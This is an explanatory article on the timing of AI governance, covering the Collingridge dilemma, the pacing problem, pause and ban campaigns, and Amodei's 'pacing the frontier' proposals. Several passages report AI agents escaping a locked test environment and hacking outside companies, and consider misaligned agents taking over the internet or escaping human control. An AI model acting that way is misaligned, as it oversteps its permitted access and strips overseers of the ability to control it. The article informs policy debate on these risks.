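# When should institutions act on advanced AI? Urgency, timing and the speed of response

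## What is the question of timing, and why is it hard for AI?

The question of timing in AI policy is when institutions should act on the most capable AI systems, and how fast they should move once they decide to. An institution can act now on what it already knows, wait and learn more, or prepare a measure and hold it back until a stated condition, or trigger, occurs.

Acting too early and acting too late have both done damage before. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, while governments now struggle with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. Preparing a measure in advance may help avoid both mistakes. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "if-then commitments", under which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X. According to *Frontier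 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Karnofsky argued that people can prepare in this way without first agreeing on whether the danger is near. Until the condition occurs, the main burden is designing and running the tests, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But someone still has to choose the right condition early and keep testing for it. Waiting to act also does not always leave society with the most freedom. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that restraint today has an option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, because society can then still halt a technology that turns out to be too dangerous.

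Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems in use or in development, and their expected successors. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by an international group of experts, found that the best systems were improving significantly from month to month and that products in many sectors and countries relied on a small number of models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

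### Who can act, and in what form

Governments can bind companies by passing laws and empowering regulators to write detailed rules, and in a crisis they can use emergency powers to act within days. States also have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, as Chesterman points out, but a few private companies decide what gets built, how quickly and with what safeguards. A government that wants to act early therefore depends on information those companies hold.

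A scientific academy is a body of elected researchers, such as the Royal Society in Britain, that advises governments and the public. It can assess evidence, issue warnings and bring rival experts together. It has no power to compel anyone to act, but it can speak long before a legislature agrees on a bill.

Professional associations, such as the American Academy of Actuaries, are membership bodies for an occupation or discipline. They write codes of conduct and technical standards, and they can discipline members who break them. The threat of discipline matters more when people need the membership to work, as lawyers do in many places. Engineers who train AI models generally don't need to belong to an association.

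"Action" on AI can mean a statement, a voluntary commitment, a binding rule or a halt, and people who agree that action is urgent may have different ones in mind. A statement declares a view without obliging anyone to act. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, in which leading scientists and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a voluntary commitment, signers make promises about their own conduct, as AI companies did at the White House in July 2023. Both are soft law, which works through reputation and moral pressure. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the company promises are weak because the companies write them, define the risks they cover and can revise them alone. Anthropic made such a revision in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment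 to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

A binding rule carries penalties and usually takes longer to make. It can also build on voluntary commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that companies' if-then frameworks informed later legislation in the European Union, California and New York. A halt stops development or release altogether, either temporarily or permanently. Companies could agree to one, or a state could order it. The best-known call for a halt is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

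### Rules for sectors and rules for models

Binding rules on AI can apply to how it is used or to the model itself. Sector-specific regulation governs the use of AI in one field, such as medicine or finance, and that field's regulator makes and enforces it. Chesterman notes, for example, that traffic law in many countries makes it an offence to leave a car unattended. Lawmakers have to amend such provisions before driverless cars can use the roads.

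Model-level regulation places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, however the models are later used. California's SB 53, for example, imposes obligations on developers of frontier models. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an exception to the US federal government's move towards deregulation. Model-level regulation can coexist with regulation of uses, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, proposes tailored rules for frontier developers as a complement to rules on uses.

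The choice between acting through sector regulators and placing duties on developers affects when institutions can act. A sector regulator already has a statute, staff and inspectors, and can often start by adjusting them, whereas duties on developers usually need a new law. Once in force, though, a rule on developers can apply before any hospital or bank uses the model.

### The Collingridge dilemma

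The standard account of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become slow and expensive. This is because of entrenchment, in which other technologies, habits and investments come to depend on the first technology, so that changing it means changing all of them. Companies and users with a stake in the technology also resist change at that stage.

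The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes that resistance as the main obstacle late in a technology's life, because by then groups with a stake in keeping the technology have formed around it.

Collingridge thought the dilemma was manageable, though later writers often treat it as proof that control always comes too early or too late. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument. He argued that because nobody can forecast the effects of a new technology, it is sensible to make decisions that people can correct. A decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and if the mistake does little harm and can be undone soon. This involves keeping several technical options open, preferring options with low fixed costs,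 and watching for errors after the decision as well as before it. Collingridge also listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs that a technology is inflexible.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can estimate the cost or the benefit without the forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That helps in choosing between two designs when one is easier to reverse, but it does not help a government decide how much to pay for that design, so Croy's objection still holds on that point. Croy proposes a more modest solution, which is that most technologies allow some reliable prediction,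 and a society should make sure that at least some of the paths it pursues are correctable.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This gap also limits the dilemma's use as a guide to timing, since it describes a trade-off without giving a date.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave an influential account of it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that emerging technologies are accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, rulemaking has grown rigid and courts take years. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others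 under no meaningful oversight. In 2001, for example, an appeals court in the American antitrust case against Microsoft was judging conduct that was six years old, in a market that had long since changed.

Some of the lag between a technology and its regulation is deliberate. Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that regulators wait to see whether a technology will survive and what it does in practice, because a rule for a product that soon disappears is wasted effort and a premature rule may be badly aimed. A long lag therefore doesn't prove that an institution failed, since that depends on whether it was learning in the meantime or was merely stuck.

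The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem overlap, but the dilemma concerns knowledge and entrenchment, while the pacing problem concerns speed. A parliament could be able to legislate overnight and still not know what to prohibit in a technology's first years, or have perfect foresight and still take a decade to pass the bill. Some writers merge the two ideas. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on a blog hostile to internet regulation, treats the dilemma as largely a restatement of the pacing problem, with early control as its implied remedy. Carvão and colleagues keep them apart and say that the pacing problem compounds the dilemma. That seems the better reading, because slow procedures use up the period in which a technology is still easy to change.

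### The motor car as an example of both

Collingridge's example was the car in 1908. Its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could foresee what mass motoring would do to the air, oil reserves or social life. Lawmakers did know about some of the harm. In the House of Lords on 29 July 1908, according to Hansard (1908), a speaker complained that motor traffic, because of its dust, was a "terrible scourge" for people who lived beside the roads. A Royal Commission had already suggested altering the structure of the car, treating the road surface and regulating speed. Lawmakers therefore knew what might reduce the dust, but they could not have acted on leaded petrol, which did not yet exist.

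Unlike the harm from exhaust fumes, road deaths required no forecast by the 1920s. Yet Britain still had no driving test, no highway code and no coherent system of road signs. Tes' *Wheels of change* calls the Road Traffic Act of 1930 the first serious attempt at control, and 7,300 people died on the roads that year. The law had not kept up with a visible harm, so ignorance cannot explain the missing driving test in 1929 the way it explains the missing rules on exhaust fumes in 1908.

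Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to control exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks* takes this as evidence that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. But the article counts regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Why AI is a hard case

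Car exhaust was comparatively easy to understand, since chemists knew the pollutants even where the engines were new. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have had more trouble with risks that arise through unfamiliar mechanisms or depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits all of these descriptions. Many of its social risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed it at scale, as *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, notes, citing Collingridge.

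The prospects for control are more mixed. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so governments have few places to inspect. According to the same article, nuclear power's safety record is partly due to the concentration of risk in relatively few facilities. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model from its own servers far more quickly than a country can rebuild its roads. But nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on other people's computers. The large data centres behind frontier models show several of Collingridge's warning signs, above all heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. When many products depend on one model, a change to it affects all of them.

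Because people adopt AI so quickly, institutions have less time to find out which of these considerations will matter most. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years, according to Tekla Emborg in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, because it dealt with systems built for specific purposes. Negotiators were still arguing over frontier models in the last weeks of talks in 2023.

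Emborg sees faster oversight and slower technology as the two ways to close such a gap. Faster oversight alone does not solve the problem of knowledge. Some current rules, for instance, require developers to manage risks if the computing power used to train their model exceeds a threshold. Developers have since learned to raise a model's capabilities by using more computing power when it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may make the thresholds less effective. A faster legislature would have put such a threshold in force sooner, but it would still have needed an easy way to change it.

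## Who has called for prompt action on AI, and what did they ask for?

Researchers and public figures have called for prompt action on advanced AI at least once a year since March 2023. Scientists and campaigners led the early calls. By 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies were asking governments to help slow the companies' work. The demands also changed, from a fixed-length pause to a ban with conditions for lifting it, and then to a managed pace of development.

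### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised the first of these calls, an open letter. Its signers asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). They wanted the labs to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a pause on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

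More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The leading companies continued their work anyway. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, claimed that it had some influence on governments. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter may have helped, but the EU had been working on its law since 2021 and ChatGPT was already famous, so the timing is weak evidence of the letter's influence. Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024),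 an anniversary post by one of the institute's founders, makes the more plausible claim that the letter started a worldwide debate about halting AI development.

### From a one-sentence warning to a list of measures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It named no policy and set no deadline, so people with very different plans could sign it. The organisers mainly wanted to publicise how many experts took the danger seriously.

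Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason for acting quickly in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He noted that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and said it was "not too early" to set up institutions for AI. This argument for preparing holds even if the danger is far off. The companies whose executives had signed the statement went on to train larger models.

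A year later, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed specific measures in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024). They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to immediately adopt rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. No leading lab had agreed to the pause, but companies and legislators have since written such triggers into their frameworks and laws.

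### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence, 2025

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on limits that no developer or user of AI may cross. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists several Nobel laureates and former heads of state among the supporters, along with Hinton, Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

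Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, with a month to go, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed an appeal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. The campaigners had hoped to see such an agreement finished by the deadline. The United States and China have taken a smaller step by starting to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which can help them manage an accident but doesn't prohibit anything.

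In October 2025, a month after the red-lines call, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. This was a stronger demand than its earlier call for a pause. The prohibition would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people from outside the field, such as Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump.

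The 2023 pause would have ended on a set date regardless of what people had learned, while the 2025 ban would end only when there was a consensus that they had learned enough. That condition fits the ban's purpose better, but it leaves open who decides that a consensus exists. If a few respected scientists can always withhold agreement, the ban is close to permanent. The ban has some support in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders declared a national emergency over AI after the November 2026 elections and urged colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

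### AI company employees ask for the means to slow down

Two events in the summer of 2026 brought the companies' own staff into the debate. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

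A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs on the first day. Willison (2026) found 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

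In a one-sentence request quoted by SmarterX, the signers asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI backed the letter, saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

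The letter was easy to sign because it committed no company to anything and set no deadline, but its request addressed a real obstacle. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and labs that agree to slow down together need some way to check that the others are doing it. Building those checks takes time, so a government that waits to start until it wants a slowdown may have no way to arrange one.

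### Amodei's first essay, September 2026

Within two months, some signers had moved from asking for tools to asking for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development in a 3,800-word essay, as Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

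Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI incident. Amodei accepted that it had done little damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

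The plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that others could verify what it was doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

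Amodei also explained why the 2023 pause had made "little sense" at the time. Models then could barely act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, the best time for a delay is shortly before models become dangerous, when researchers can learn the most from them. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't cover everything the 2023 signers wanted. Companies could have drafted shared safety protocols and trained auditors without powerful models to study, and that work was still largely unfinished when Amodei wrote.

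Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported its direction. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported, however, that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. According to Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, citing China, and said the companies themselves were responsible for safety. David Sacks, who shaped the administration's light approach to AI, replied that the companies were at the frontier of AI and could slow down without anyone's permission. On 29 September the labs signed the voluntary White House Accord.

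Sacks had a point, because Anthropic had not slowed down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that in early November the evaluator METR found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### The November sequel and its proposed law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

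- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even a training run, through a defined procedure.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
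- An agency would hold back models that reach certain capabilities until their safety and security had caught up.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh likens the powers to block training to a licensing system and considers them the most far-reaching part of the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei proposes that states could go further than the federal law, and that a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

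Like the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the waiting period would last a fixed length of time. But a new one would begin with each major model, and a company could keep training, selling and studying its models during that time. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

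Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the rule for itself, with a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links this to the pressure that investors and competitors put on AI labs. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days supports Amodei's claim that only a law can make every company comply.

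Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo on the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies would raise only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that they didn't name an enforcer or specify a waiting period.

### Is the plan regulatory capture?

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders obtain rules that protect them from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large lab with one family of models can absorb but a small company that adapts many models for business customers cannot.

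How far this applies depends on which companies the law would cover, and Amodei's outline is for frontier models. In October, Sacks had questioned the coverage of a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is plausible if the threshold is fixed, since computing gets cheaper and more companies exceed it each year. Legislators could address this by letting a regulator raise the threshold. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter, and a law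 that exempts all of them would leave those concerns unaddressed.

Suspicion about motives is also reasonable. In the September essay, Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so a commercial motive is a reason to examine the bill's details but doesn't settle whether the danger is urgent.

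### Critics who want more

Others objected that Amodei had asked for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says a 14-day wait is like barely touching the brakes when the driver ought to stop.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much such delays would slow AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used its model of how quickly AI might automate AI research. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout,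 would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Its six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on the group's view of how AI research speeds up.

Lifland believes that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States leads China by far less than that, so Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei expects a year or two of extra safety work to achieve a great deal. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control these systems, which nobody can yet measure.

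By early December the essays had not led to any federal law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Senate Democrats were preparing a broad AI bill for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

### How widely do people share the urgency?

In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans said that the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% said that they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. These figures don't show how soon people want the guardrails.

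The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The exact figure of 64% deserves some caution because the institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence at the time, and people who have thought little about a subject tend to favour an option that contains the word "safe".

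AI researchers were more divided. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most wanted more research on reducing the risks, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey took place almost three years before AI companies reported that their models were speeding up AI research, so the researchers' views on pace may well have changed.

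## What are the arguments for acting now and for waiting?

Part of the dispute over when to act on AI comes from treating preparation and restriction as the same kind of action. A government can prepare by hiring people who can test models, collecting reports from companies, or giving an agency powers it may never use. It can also restrict what companies build or release today. Some arguments for urgency support only preparation, and most arguments for waiting are objections to restriction.

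### Urgent preparation and urgent restriction

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Someone can want society to build that ability now without wanting anyone to use it yet. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took roughly this position.

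*Radical Optionality*, a policy essay, argues for preparation. It assumes there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It also assumes that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, and that governments will inevitably have to oversee a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses. Anyone who accepts these assumptions has reason to want governments that can respond to a broad range of scenarios, whatever they think about slowing AI down.

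Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who are the best-known critics of drastic AI policy, agree with much of this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they support more research on risks, transparency requirements for developers, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call these "no regret" policies because each would help however AI turns out.

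Preparation still has drawbacks. Reporting takes staff time, and an agency with the power to block a model may use that power badly. But these drawbacks are small compared with those of stopping a company's main project, so a weaker argument is enough to justify preparation.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding to prepare a measure and the measure taking effect. The lead-time argument holds that institutions have to start before the danger is visible, because serious measures on AI take years and nobody can count on years of warning. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), used this argument against people who thought that human-level AI was decades away. He argued that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, and that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. He added that most AI researchers,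 himself included, had expected the abilities of ChatGPT to be decades away.

Suppose a law takes four years to prepare and the first clear warning comes one year before the harm. A legislature that waits for the warning leaves the public unprotected for three years, even if it does everything right from then on.

But the same reasoning applies to every danger anyone can imagine, so it can't help a government decide which ones deserve a four-year effort. It also assumes that the government knows what to prepare. A defender can answer that institutions should begin with the work that takes longest and depends least on the details of the danger. Skilled model testers and a legal right of access to models would be useful whether the danger turned out to be hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. A detailed list of forbidden capabilities can wait. Lead time is therefore a strong reason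 to prepare, but it does little to justify restrictions today.

### Irreversibility

If AI might cause permanent harm, and a society can end a delay whenever it chooses, then it should prefer the delay for as long as it is unsure. Ralston made this argument to the people who build frontier AI in *Stop!* (November 2026), arguing that a self-improving system could act at a speed and scale that humans cannot match and could copy itself millions of times, so "if we lose control, we may never recover it".

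Bengio adds that legislators usually improve a law by closing its loopholes after companies have found them, but that people might not get many chances to close the loopholes an AI system smarter than the best legal team would probably find. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct doesn't help after a mistake that takes away their power to correct it.

Restraint can also be hard to undo. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that keeping dangerous AI out of circulation would require licensing models and restricting downloadable ones. Because other powerful digital technologies will follow AI and raise the same questions, they argue, the result could be a permanent expansion of the state's control over what people build, publish and research. The irreversibility argument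 also has no natural limit, since a rule that any chance of permanent loss outweighs any temporary loss would justify stopping almost everything.

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples provides a partial answer. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software through export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly present this as a warning against overreach, but it also shows that a democracy can reverse a restriction, whereas extinction is permanent.

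The argument works best when people apply it to a particular step and ask whether that step could be reversed. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and people may be unable to regain control of AI that improves itself without human oversight, but a bank can switch off a poor chatbot.

### Entrenchment

According to the entrenchment argument, rules on AI are easier to make now than later, because companies and users are coming to depend on AI and the industry has ever more money with which to resist change. This is the later half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established. Bengio noted in 2024 that powerful lobbies were already working against regulation, and that by some estimates quadrillions of dollars were at stake. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing a potential market of more than $30 trillion,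 a figure cited in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is critical of the company.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how competition pushes organisations to adopt AI quickly and become dependent on it before they have weighed the costs or asked why they need it. When a technology develops slowly, as stem-cell research did, societies can debate these questions before it spreads, but they did not do so with AI.

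Klowden and Tao say that because AI is already everywhere, strict regulation now would mostly shut down its better uses, such as scientific research, while wasteful and malicious uses continued. If they are right, the argument for acting now is weaker, because the time when strict rules would have done less harm to good uses has already passed.

That conclusion applies better to existing uses than to future models. No hospital yet depends on a model that a company will train next year, so each new generation gives governments another chance to set conditions before people come to rely on it. The number of users may also overstate how much people depend on existing models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, which is consistent with the entrenchment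 argument.

Technologies gain opponents as well as defenders as they spread, so the politics have not fully matched this argument. By mid-2026 the industry was far richer than in 2023, yet Amodei observed that a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to acting.

### Mismatch of speed

Amodei made that observation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argues that AI capabilities have grown exponentially with computing power for over a decade, and that models that could hardly program four years earlier now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Because Congress can take several years to act, he expects a response at the normal pace to deal with systems that no longer exist. He concludes that governments need both to act sooner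 and to become able to act faster.

The mismatch argument depends on AI improving quickly, so it gets weaker if progress stalls. The lead-time argument would still hold if AI were improving slowly, as long as nobody knew when the danger would arrive.

Amodei accepts that governments are often slow for good reason, since they have grave powers and should not use them hastily. He thought that binding safety rules in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In the June essay, he calls for mandatory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Frontier models would go through something like the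 safety checks on new aircraft, and the government could block a release. He reserved tougher measures for a later stage, when AI might resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and advised against getting "ahead of ourselves". Three months later, he called for slower development.

That quick change of position illustrates the mismatch, but it also supports the objection that if AI changes so fast that ordinary laws arrive too late, a hurried law will soon be out of date as well. Amodei proposes writing rules for the dangers that are already emerging while laying foundations for a faster response to the next ones. It is hard to say whether a legislature can do that without giving an agency too much discretion.

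The mismatch can also be a reason for faster approval rather than more regulation. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects AI to produce far more candidates than regulators can handle. He worries more that regulators will hold up the products of AI-assisted science than that they will miss risks. In June he used the same argument to ask for both tighter control of frontier models and quicker approval of medicines.

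### Early rules may fix the wrong target

One argument for waiting is that a government that regulates early will probably burden the wrong activities and miss the ones that need regulating. A rule has to specify what it covers, such as a capability, a type of user or an amount of computing power, and early in a technology's life nobody knows which of these will matter most. Legislators also find it hard to amend a law once it is in force, so on this view the government should wait until the risks are clearer.

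Some of the best evidence that it is hard to write rules before the risks arrive comes from Anthropic, which wrote itself a voluntary safety policy in advance. Amodei reports that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic's experience was one reason Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that tried to address catastrophic risks in advance.

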